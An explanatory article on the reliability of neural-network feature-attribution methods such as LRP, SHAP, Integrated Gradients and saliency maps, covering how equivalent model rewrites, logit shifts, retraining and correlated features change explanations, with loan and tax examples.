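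Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its LRP or DeepLIFT scores. Neither does multiplying everything that enters a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, because the changes cancel in each share. The scores do change when a rewriting moves a constant from one step to another or adds terms that cancel out. Moving a constant this way is routine in image networks.

### Merging batch normalisation

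Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep signals in a convenient range during training. After training, such a layer applies a fixed formula to each signal $a_i$:

$$\gamma_i\,\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+\beta_i$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are an average and a spread recorded during training, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned. This is only multiplication and addition, so an engineer can merge it into the next layer. If that layer has weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, the merged layer has

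$$w'_i=\frac{\gamma_iw_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad b'=b+\sum_iw_i\Bigl(\beta_i-\frac{\gamma_i\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\Bigr)$$

Engineers often do this before deployment because the merged network runs faster. Its predictions are the same apart from rounding.

LRP scores can change when a normalisation layer is merged into the next layer, even though the predictions stay the same. Take two signals of 4 and 2. The normalisation layer subtracts 3 from the first, and subtracts 1 from the second and doubles the result, which gives 1 and 2. The next unit adds them to get 3. If LRP passes relevance straight through the normalisation layer, the signals receive scores of 1 and 2. The merged unit computes 4 + 2 × 2 − 5, which is also 3. If LRP ignores the constant, each signal contributes 4, so each receives a score of 1.5.

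In *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) compared merging these layers with skipping them when computing LRP. For convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, they preferred the heatmaps from the merged version. For fully connected networks, neither version gave usable heatmaps, because both highlighted the whole middle of the image, even though the networks classified 97% to 98% of handwritten digits correctly. The researchers judged the heatmaps by eye, looking for strong colour on the object and little on the background. This is a reasonable way to test whether a heatmap looks right, but it can't establish which version better describes the network.

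Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found a way to identify errors in attribution maps. They arranged four photographs in a grid and cut connections inside the network so that each class score could depend on only one of them. Any relevance the map assigned to the other three was then an error.

Rao and colleagues next rewrote a VGG19 network, a standard image classifier, without changing its outputs. They inserted a layer with two extra units. One summed the signals from the photographs that could not affect the score, and the other computed the same sum with a minus sign, so the two cancelled out in the following layer. But the version of LRP they tested follows only positive contributions. If the relevant photograph contributed 10 and the extra units contributed 990 and −990, for example, LRP would ignore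 the −990 and assign 99% of the relevance to photographs with no influence on the score. In the experiment, nearly all of the relevance went to such photographs.

Nobody would build such a layer by accident. Before the rewriting, the same version of LRP had passed this test, and it localised objects better than any other method in the study. Rao and colleagues conclude that LRP can perform very well but that users need to choose its rules and settings carefully. Good results on one version of a network also may not carry over to an equivalent one.

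### The same probabilities from different logits

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy implementation invariance, but this doesn't protect them if the output they explain isn't the one the user cares about. A classifier with several classes turns its logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_je^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^t$, which cancels, so the predicted probabilities don't change. This is true even if $t$ depends on the input.

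A classifier with two logits, $2x_1$ and 0, ignores its second feature, $x_2$. Adding $3x_2$ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input. At (1, 1), for example, the first class still has a probability of 88%. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 3), and so do its Integrated Gradients and Shapley values at that input, with a baseline of (0, 0). The irrelevant feature $x_2$ now looks like the most important one. This violates none of the methods' axioms, because the original and rewritten logits are different functions of the input.

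Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue from this that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. Someone could produce almost any saliency map by adding an arbitrary function to the logits. Many popular methods, including the original saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues and the usual form of Grad-CAM, explain logits.

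Tests of explanations can have the same weakness. When researchers test a saliency map by deleting pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret advise measuring the change in probability or accuracy, not in a logit. A shared shift would also affect the robustness metric of Kiourti and colleagues, which treats two images as similar only if their logits are close.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activity in the top-left cell of the network's last pooling layer, multiplied it by 10, and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged. When they used Grad-CAM to locate a football, the heatmap for the logit moved from the ball to the top-left corner. The same happened with a maze and a dog. Heatmaps for the probabilities did not move. The highlighted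 corner had nothing to do with how the network told the classes apart. Lerma and Lucas point out that this differs from a heatmap that exposes a flaw in the model, such as recognising horses by a watermark.

The demonstration covers a few images and a deliberately altered network. Training gives a network no direct reason to add or remove a shift shared by all the logits, because the error signals it sends back to them always sum to zero. An unaltered network therefore probably keeps some shared shift from its random starting weights, but that alone is no reason to expect a large one.

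### Why ordinary gradients still look sensible

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is odd that they so often highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation. One can treat $e^{z_i}$ as a relative measure of how likely an image is to occur together with class $i$. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the logit is then

$$\nabla_xz_i(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=i)$$

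The gradient of the "dog" logit points towards changes that would make the image a more typical picture of a dog. A shift shared by all the logits changes which images count as typical but not how the network separates dogs from cats. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that gradients look sensible when the images the network implicitly treats as typical resemble the real data.

They tested the idea by training four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that improved the match with the real data, and another had one that worsened it. To measure the match, they used each network's gradients to generate images for a class and checked how often an independent classifier recognised them.

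| Training | Accuracy of the network | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59% |
| Term to improve the match | 72.2% | 73% |
| Term to worsen the match | 74.9% | 16% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80% |

The gradients of the two best-matched networks were also the best at identifying pixels that the network could do without, and those of the worst-matched network did worst. When the researchers deleted pixels from images given to the ordinary network, gradients from the two best-matched networks were a better guide than its own. A map can evidently be useful because it reflects the data, even if it comes from a different model.

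The results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it. The penalty on large gradients doesn't explicitly require a match with the data, yet it produced the best match. Perhaps smoothness makes gradients look good, and the match with the data is a side effect. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training should produce a match at all. Either way, a saliency map that highlights the dog is weak evidence that it describes how the classifier chose between "dog" and its alternatives.

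### Explaining probabilities or differences

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding tools based on logit gradients. The simplest substitute is to explain the probability instead of the logit. In the example with two logits, the gradient of the first probability is (0.21, 0) both before and after the shift.

A drawback of probabilities is that their gradients nearly vanish when the model is confident. At $x_1=4$ the first class has a probability of 99.97%, and its gradient is about (0.0007, 0). Srinivas and Fleuret make a similar point about gradients of the training loss, which a shared shift does not change. In confident cases, these gradients are so close to zero that random noise from training can outweigh them. Integrated Gradients is less affected because it also averages over the part of the path where the probability is still rising.

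Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems. A shared shift cancels, and in the example the gradient of the difference is (2, 0) however confident the model is. With more than two classes, the user has to choose a comparison. An explanation of "dog rather than wolf" may highlight the ears, while "dog rather than car" highlights the fur. A user who wants no particular comparison can explain the log-odds of the class, which compare it with all the others at once:

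$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=z_i-\log\sum_{j\ne i}e^{z_j}$$

A model with a single output for a yes-or-no question, such as the usual boosted-tree model of loan default, doesn't have this problem. Its one logit is the log-odds, which the probability determines completely.

### Scores for a network's internal parts

Engineers also use gradients to score the parts of a network, for example when deciding which parts to remove to make it smaller. These gradients measure how much the model's error would change if its weights, rather than its inputs, changed slightly. These scores are not feature attributions, though both are often called gradient-based explanations.

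One example is the attention head, a component of language models that sets how much the processing of each word draws on every other word. It multiplies one word by a table of query weights and another by a table of key weights, then multiplies the two results together. If an engineer multiplies all the query weights by $c$ and all the key weights by $1/c$, the factors cancel and the network's output stays the same. The gradients do not. Suppose a head has just one query weight and one key weight, and that the error rises by 1 whenever their product rises by 1:

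| | Original | Rescaled with $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Query weight, key weight | 2, 3 | 20, 0.3 |
| Product | 6 | 6 |
| Gradients for the two weights | 3, 2 | 0.3, 20 |
| Combined size of the gradients | 3.6 | 20.0 |

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proved that such rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads whatsoever. If the original gradients for a head's query and key weights have sizes $q$ and $k$, the head's combined score after rescaling is

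$$S(c)=\sqrt{\frac{q^2}{c^2}+c^2k^2}$$

A head's score has a minimum of $\sqrt{2qk}$ and no maximum. One can produce any given ranking by choosing a level above every head's minimum, then scaling each head separately so that the scores rise from that level in the desired order. The theorem assumes that none of these gradients is zero and that each head can be scaled independently. If several heads share key weights, the theorem applies to the groups of heads instead.

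Kim then audited trained networks. In 66 tests on layers of language models, he rescaled the heads by factors between 0.125 and 10, confirmed that no prediction changed, and compared the three highest-scoring heads before and after. The median overlap was one third, or one head in three. Picking three of a layer's 12 heads at random would give an average overlap of one quarter.

Those factors were a deliberate stress test. With factors between 0.5 and 2, the average overlap for one model, DistilBERT, was 0.79, compared with 0.51 for the full range. The paired weights in published models are also fairly well balanced. In the eight models that Kim checked, factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to equalise them. But some model-compression tools routinely rescale paired weights, so an engineer who prunes a model afterwards may get a ranking that partly reflects the rescaling.

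The largest difference came from an ELECTRA model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 95.18%. Kim removed the 22 heads with the lowest gradient scores, out of 144. Accuracy fell to 50.92%, about the same as guessing, when the scores came from the original weights, but only to 94.84% when they came from the rescaled weights. The two sets of removed heads had 18 in common, but the set chosen using the original weights included every head in the final layer, while the other left two of those heads in place.

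The published weights gave the very poor list and an arbitrary rescaling gave the good one, so this result does not show that rescaling spoils a sound measurement. This gap was the largest in 14 such tests. With milder rescaling factors, the gap was 18 percentage points for a model that detects paraphrases and less than one point for another film-review model.

Kim tested three remedies. The first is to switch off each head and measure how much the outputs change, which requires an extra run of the model for every head. The second, which needs less computation, is to multiply the size of each weight by the size of its gradient. In the small example, this gives 6 for each weight before and after rescaling. The third is to balance each pair of weights to equal size before computing any gradients. Each remedy selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests.

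Kim notes that after balancing, both versions of a network lose the same heads, but losing them can still ruin its accuracy. Balancing is a convention, like measuring every income in the same currency. Both balancing and the product that takes less compute work only for simple rescaling. Some components, such as the small add-on matrices used to adapt language models, also allow their internal directions to be mixed. Kim derived a score that this mixing doesn't change, but it applies to the component as a whole and can't rank the directions within it.

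Rescaling does not affect input gradients. The rescaled network is the same function of its inputs, so its output changes at the same rate with respect to each input. Kim checked this on 32 images with a vision transformer. The directions of the input gradients before and after rescaling had a similarity of at least 0.99998 out of 1, and the small differences were consistent with rounding. The audit therefore provides no evidence against saliency maps or Integrated Gradients, even though it includes warnings about gradients.

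### When the implementation should matter

The basic argument for implementation invariance is that credit for an output belongs to the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training may produce either of two equivalent networks depending on its random starting point, and that this shouldn't change the attributions. For a taxpayer, this is hard to dispute. Deductions shouldn't count for −0.5 at one tax office and −1 at another because the programmers subtracted the allowance at different points. A refused applicant also shouldn't get new reasons because a software supplier merged two layers.

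But the axiom is in tension with faithfulness, because the two tax programs compute their output in different ways. A method that must give them identical attributions can't show this difference, so it can't fully explain either program.

Suppose one unit in a credit model subtracts 5 points from applicants in a certain district and another unit adds the 5 points back. The district has no effect on anyone's score, and an implementation-invariant method gives it zero, which is the right answer for the applicant. But an engineer who plans to remove units needs to know about both, because deleting only one would change the scores of applicants in that district by 5 points.

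LRP's heatmap for the rewritten VGG19 was a poor description of both the network's computation and the influences on its output. The network processed the other photographs and then cancelled them out, but the heatmap included the positive unit and not the negative one. LRP therefore can't be defended here just because its explanation depends on the implementation. Any explanation of internal workings has to, but that alone doesn't make it accurate.

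Kim's rescaled attention heads draw on the same words to the same extent as the originals and pass on the same results. Only the units of an intermediate number have changed, so a score that changes with them is useless even to an engineer who cares only about the internals. Switching off a whole head is a better measurement because the result depends on how the network divides work among its heads, which is what the engineer wants to know, and not on the units. Merged batch normalisation is harder to classify. It could be a new computation with fewer steps or the old one written more briefly, and there may be no correct answer.

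Kim cites a similar dispute over attention weights. Jain and Wallace constructed very different attention patterns that left a model's predictions almost unchanged, which suggested that the patterns didn't explain the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this conclusion depends on what an explanation is supposed to do. Implementation invariance likewise seems to be a sensible requirement when an explanation is meant to tell people which inputs influenced a result, but the wrong one when it is meant to tell engineers how a network works inside.

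Even where the axiom is appropriate, it is a weaker requirement than it may seem, because it applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Separately trained networks almost never meet this condition, so a method can satisfy the axiom and still give very different attributions for two models whose outputs match on every real case.

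## Different models that fit the data equally well

Data constrain a model's behaviour only for the kinds of input they contain. Suppose the lender stores two income figures for every applicant, in units of 10,000, with $x_1$ taken from the application form and $x_2$ from the employer. The two figures were equal for every past applicant. Three models that use $x_1$, $x_2$ and their average as the score therefore give identical scores to everyone in the data, so no test on those data can distinguish them. The table shows marginal SHAP attributions for an applicant who earns 4, when past applicants earned 5 on average.

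| Model | Score | Attribution to form | Attribution to employer | Score if the form says 4 and the employer says 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | 0 | −1 | 6 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| $3x_1-2x_2$ | 4 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

The attributions disagree, but each correctly describes its own model. The last column shows this, because a typing error on the form would lead the models to give four different scores. No past applicant had two different figures, so nothing in training corrected how the models behave when the figures differ. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data equally well, so there is no limit to how large the attributions can be. An applicant scored by the last model would learn that the employer's figure counted in their favour.

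Conditional SHAP gives each figure −0.5 for all four models, because it uses only realistic cases and the models agree on all of those. The explanation no longer depends on which model the lender has, so it can't reveal which figure that model uses.

Which of these models training produces often depends on chance. When a linear model, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, is trained by gradient descent, each step changes a weight in proportion to the error times the feature's value. The two features always have equal values, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Random starting weights of 0.6 and −0.4 end up at 1 and 0, while −0.4 and 0.6 end up at 0 and 1. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, also shrinks the difference and so brings the weights closer to equal.

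### A ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete

Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, but many are strongly correlated, or collinear. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of collinear features can have all of these properties:

- *Faithful*: the ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution to $j$ is larger.
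- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom, which concerns sums.)

The attributions here measure a feature's overall importance, for example the average size of its SHAP values over many cases.

The four-line proof assumes that training can produce a model $f$ that gives $j$ the larger attribution and a model $f'$ that gives $k$ the larger attribution, like the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ above. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, $j$ also comes first for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ has to put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

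The argument therefore depends on the assumption that both models can occur. Caraker and colleagues defend this assumption with a symmetry argument. If swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside a trained model gives a second, equally accurate model with the two attributions exchanged and their order reversed. Training may not reach both models, and it can do so only if there is some randomness in the procedure or the data.

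In practice, anyone who explains a single model gives up stability. Anyone who averages attributions over many models gives up completeness, because interchangeable features end up tied. A lender could also give up faithfulness by always listing income before debt, but if the two features are interchangeable, that order would be wrong for half of the models. Caraker and colleagues argue that only the single-model and averaging options are worth considering. They leave out methods that report a probability or a range instead of a definite order, though these may well be the most informative.

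### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on measurements of breast tumours. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped between models 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair of features, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time because one was clearly more important. Overall, 37% of pairs were unstable, flipping more than 10% of the time. Part of this instability came from evaluating each model on different patients, and the share of unstable pairs was 23% when all models were evaluated on the same patients.

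In a survey of 77 public data sets, with 20 models for each, 68% of the data sets had an unstable pair of correlated features. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. These figures show that instability is common, but they don't measure how much of a typical ranking changes, because one unstable pair is enough for a data set to count.

The severity also varies more than the phrase "coin flip", which the paper uses often, suggests. For boosted trees, the researchers derived a formula for how much more often the model uses the feature it picks first than a rival with correlation $\rho$:

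$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Training without random sampling produced no flips, but they reappeared when the models were trained on different random subsets of the rows.

In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, the researchers split income into five correlated features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43.2% would get a different main reason from at least one of the models. But the researchers built the simulation to contain this problem. On 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an online lender, none of the correlated pairs of features was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age counted about three times as much, so the models all ranked age higher.

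Caraker and colleagues describe their result for language models as preliminary. They fine-tuned a small model, DistilBERT, on sentences from film reviews with five random seeds, and ranked the words in test sentences by how much attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent word pairs. However, a pair counts as unstable if just one of the five models orders it differently, and the rankings of whole sentences had an average correlation of 0.956. Attention weights are also not SHAP values, and the theorem's extension to them is unproved.

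### Retraining with a different seed

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, studied neural networks trained to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid, in a collection of 77,483 chest X-rays. They trained the same network several times and changed only settings that have nothing to do with the task, such as the random seed. They then trained a simple classifier to guess which of two networks an explanation came from. If the classifier is right in a share $a$ of cases, the consistency of the two networks' explanations is

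$$1-2\,|a-0.5|$$

This is 1 if the classifier can do no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. Average consistency was 33% for SHAP and 17% for Integrated Gradients.

The 33% means that the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time, not that 33% of the explanations agreed. It could do so from a small, systematic difference, for example if one network's scores were all slightly higher. The figure therefore doesn't measure how different two maps would look to a doctor. Watson and colleagues' example images do differ over the lungs and heart, as well as in the background.

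Support vector machines, a kernel method that classifies a case by its similarity to training examples, had a consistency of 94% on handwritten digits. This isn't directly comparable with the 33%, which was for X-rays, but neural networks scored only 0% to 22% on the same digits. Training a support vector machine means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, so the seed hardly matters. The explanation is repeatable because the algorithm chooses the same model every time, even though other models would fit the data as well.

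More recent work has separated the sources of randomness. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each setting and varied the starting weights, the order of the training data or the dropout, which switches off random units during training. (The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models that give different accounts of the same data.) They compared two networks' top features only where both predicted the same class. On tabular data, different starting weights generally led to the least overlap, as expected from the linear example, where the initial difference between the weights never goes away. On images, the overlap differed less between the three sources.

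Starting weights also tended to produce fewer networks with near-best accuracy than the other two sources did. So the number of good models someone finds is a poor guide to how much those models' explanations will disagree.

Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed when they retrained the model and when they redrew SHAP's background data. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on their two small data sets, with fewer than 1,000 people each, and redrawing the background changed them more on the two large ones. They suggest that a small data set constrains the trained model less. The tumour data, with 569 patients, fit this pattern. When Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on these data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 11% when they kept one network and redrew its 50 background cases.

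### Retraining on slightly different data

Lenders also retrain because their data change. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who is refused a loan because of a low salary and then raises it. Meanwhile, the lender updates its model, and the person's credit score becomes the main obstacle.

To see how often this might happen, they added a little random noise to the data on 9,871 applicants for home-equity loans and retrained a neural network from the same starting weights. The table compares the explanations before and after retraining.

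| Method | Top-five features that stayed, with the same sign | People whose whole top five stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 55% | 1% |
| LIME | 66% | 7% |
| Kernel SHAP | 70% | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% |

With SHAP, a typical person would keep three or four of their five reasons, but very few would get the same list. Some of the change in LIME and SHAP explanations may come from the methods' own random sampling. SmoothGrad's explanations were much more consistent, but they explain a smoothed version of the model.

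Meyer and colleagues also worked out what limits the change. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the network's weights before and after it is trained further on the new data, then

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two data sets when each old case is paired with a new one as closely as possible, $L$ measures how sensitive the first model is to its inputs, $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $C$ is a small constant. The change in the input gradients is at most the change in the weights times a factor that, for a network with one hidden layer, grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the units. The derivation assumes, among other things, that training always finds a unique best solution, so it can be used to judge which settings help but not to calculate how much.

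Experiments on life-expectancy data agreed with the theory. The researchers trained one network on data from before 2012 and another on data from all years, then measured the average distance between their gradients.

| Units | Weight decay | Change in gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None | 0.295 |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, $\beta=5$ | 0.001 | 0.076 |

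The drop to 0.003 probably exaggerates the benefit, because weight decay makes a model flatter, and the resulting small gradients can't be far apart. But stronger weight decay and smoother units also made lists of top features steadier on the loan data, and the networks that Meyer and colleagues compared had similar accuracy.

They advise lenders to use both, and to continue training the old model instead of starting over. Continued training moved the weights less than half as far as starting over, but the gradients changed only slightly less (0.122 instead of 0.150). They also found that a lower learning rate kept explanations more similar after retraining. Mehrpanah and colleagues, however, found that larger training steps protect saliency maps against changes to the image. The two studies used very different networks, so they don't contradict each other, but a setting that helps with one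 kind of fragility may not help with another.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging the importance each one gives to a feature. If $\Delta$ is the true average gap in importance between two features and $\sigma$ is how much the gap varies from model to model, the chance that an average over $K$ models puts them in the wrong order is roughly

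$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt K}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Reducing this to 5% takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. In tests on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced flips from 19% to 4%. It worked less well for the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, where flips fell from 45% to 30%, and the formula calls for about 120 models. The researchers report no flips at all with 50, but they had trained only 50, so every average of that size probably used the same ones.

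An average over models is better than a ranking from one model for a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer, but worse for someone who has been refused a loan. Suppose the lender's model uses only the income figure on the form. The average over many models would give half the importance to the income figure from the employer, and an applicant who found an error in that figure could spend weeks having it corrected without changing their score.

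The lender could avoid this by basing its decision on the average of the models' outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy linearity, so the average of the models' signed attributions would then be the exact attribution for the averaged model used to refuse the applicant. Running several models takes more computation, and a few may not be enough. In the X-ray study, explanations of an ensemble of three networks had a consistency of 34%, hardly better than those of single networks.

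### Ties and groups

Another solution is to add up the attributions of features that can stand in for each other, instead of ranking those features separately. In the example with two income figures, the attributions add up to −1 for all four models, so "Your income lowered your score by 1 point" is true whichever model the lender uses. The lender has to keep the signs when adding the attributions, because adding their absolute values would give 5 for the last model.

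Caraker and colleagues suggest similar wording for a refusal where income and debt-to-income ratio are hard to separate, saying that the two are "jointly the primary risk factors". This gives the applicant a reason that won't change when the model is retrained with a different random seed, but it may not help them decide what to do. Paying off a debt is usually easier than getting a raise, and they would want to know which of the two would help under this model.

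Correlation alone is also a poor reason to group features. In the Lending Club data, it would have merged age with length of credit history, although every model distinguished between them. Caraker and colleagues instead test whether the average gap between two features is large compared with its variation between models, and report a tie if it isn't. The result depends partly on how many models the lender trains, since a small but real gap will look like a tie with five models but may not with a hundred.

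Grouping correlated features can also hide problems. If postcode stands in for race and is correlated with income, an auditor can't tell from a single score for postcode and income which of the two the lender's model uses.

### Explaining only the deployed model

The simplest reply is that the lender used only one model to refuse the applicant. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking, and that instability appears when someone retrains it or compares it with another. SHAP's random sampling can still change the explanation of a fixed model. But if an applicant asks why they were refused, other models the lender could have trained are irrelevant. An accurate attribution to the income figure on the form is the right answer, even if training with a different seed would have led to a different attribution.

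This is a good reply to a question about a past decision. Most applicants probably also want to know what to change before they apply again, and by then the lender may have a new model. An explanation that was correct on the day could be bad advice six months later. An applicant could also reasonably object to the arbitrary choice of model. If the lender had two equally accurate models and only one relied on a figure that was wrong, "our model uses that figure" would be true but wouldn't explain why the lender chose that model.

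A refusal letter should at least give reasons based on the model that made the decision and state how long those reasons are likely to hold. Where correlated features make the ranking arbitrary, the letter can give the group's total attribution first, then the feature this particular model relied on. A lender that wants people to act on its explanations could also score returning applicants with both the old and new models for a fixed period.

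## What an attribution can and cannot tell about a model's behaviour

Suppose the lender removes every source of disturbance by keeping one model, one encoding and one set of background data, and by computing SHAP exactly. An applicant who earns 4, in units of 10,000, learns that income contributed −1 to their score and wants to know whether a raise would help.

That depends on the model. In each of the four models below, income contributes to the score separately from the other features, and its contribution follows a straight line between the incomes shown. Half of the background applicants earn 2 and half earn 8.

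| Model | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 | At 8 | Attribution at 4 | Effect of a raise from 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | −1 | +1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | +1 |

The attribution is the contribution at 4 minus the average of the contributions at 2 and 8. Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers when averaged over those two baselines. Models A, B and C have the same attribution, but the raise helps under A, hurts under B and makes no difference under C. Model D responds to the raise exactly as A does, but its attribution is zero.

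### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They treat the reader of an attribution as someone running a statistical test. The reader has to decide between two ways the model might behave near this case, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income", and sees only the attribution. Specificity is the reader's lowest chance of being right among all models that behave the first way, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among those that behave the second way. Whatever rule the reader follows,

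$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 and 0.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first, which nearly always holds, is that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either way near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

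As in the table, the proof starts with any behaviour near an income of 4 and adjusts the function farther away until its background average produces the desired attribution. Completeness guarantees that this works for a single feature, and linearity extends it to models that add up separate contributions from several features. A function that rises near 4 and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attribution must treat them alike, so if it is right about one with probability $p$, it is right about the other with probability $1-p$.

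The theorem is about what a reader can infer from the numbers that SHAP and Integrated Gradients produce. Surveys sometimes misreport it, as Sarpong and Commey do when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the two axioms. The theorem also differs from the impossibility of ranking collinear features, which arises when several models fit the same data.

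The −1 is still a correct comparison with the background average, but people also use attributions to answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' overall survival. But a criterion that helps alongside some criteria and harms alongside others could also get a value near zero.

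### Average cases and real networks

The theorem concerns the worst case, and few lenders would deploy model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. Take the model $f(x)=ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and background values of −0.8 and 0.8. The attribution is $0.36a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. Their signs disagree when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. For models of this kind, the researchers proved that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

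In this example, being right 69% of the time is only as good as always answering "the output falls" without computing anything.

The experiments are more persuasive because they used ordinary trained networks. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per data set, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether attributions could predict which direction raised the output or whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

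SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result matters less in practice because each feature was a single pixel, and people rarely ask how one pixel affects a model's output.

It makes sense that gradients did better on tabular data, since both questions were about small changes. For the four models in the table, the gradients at an income of 4 are 1, −1, 0 and 1, and each gives the right answer for a raise from 4 to 5. Gradients fail for larger changes. Under model B, an applicant whose income rises from 4 to 8 gains a point, although the gradient at 4 is negative.

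### Does the map depend on the model?

In an earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of a more basic question, whether a saliency map depends at all on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

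When the network's weights were made random, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, so they could hardly help anyone find an error in the network. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

A bird in the photograph remained visible in the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so shapes in the photograph can appear in the map regardless of what the network computes.

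Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could produce these failures. If a digit is alone in the picture, a map that highlights it may be correct for the trained network and also natural for a random one. They built tasks where the two maps should differ, such as pairs of photographs in which only one determines the label. For an espresso next to a baboon, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network but both objects in the random one, and it did as well as plain gradients.

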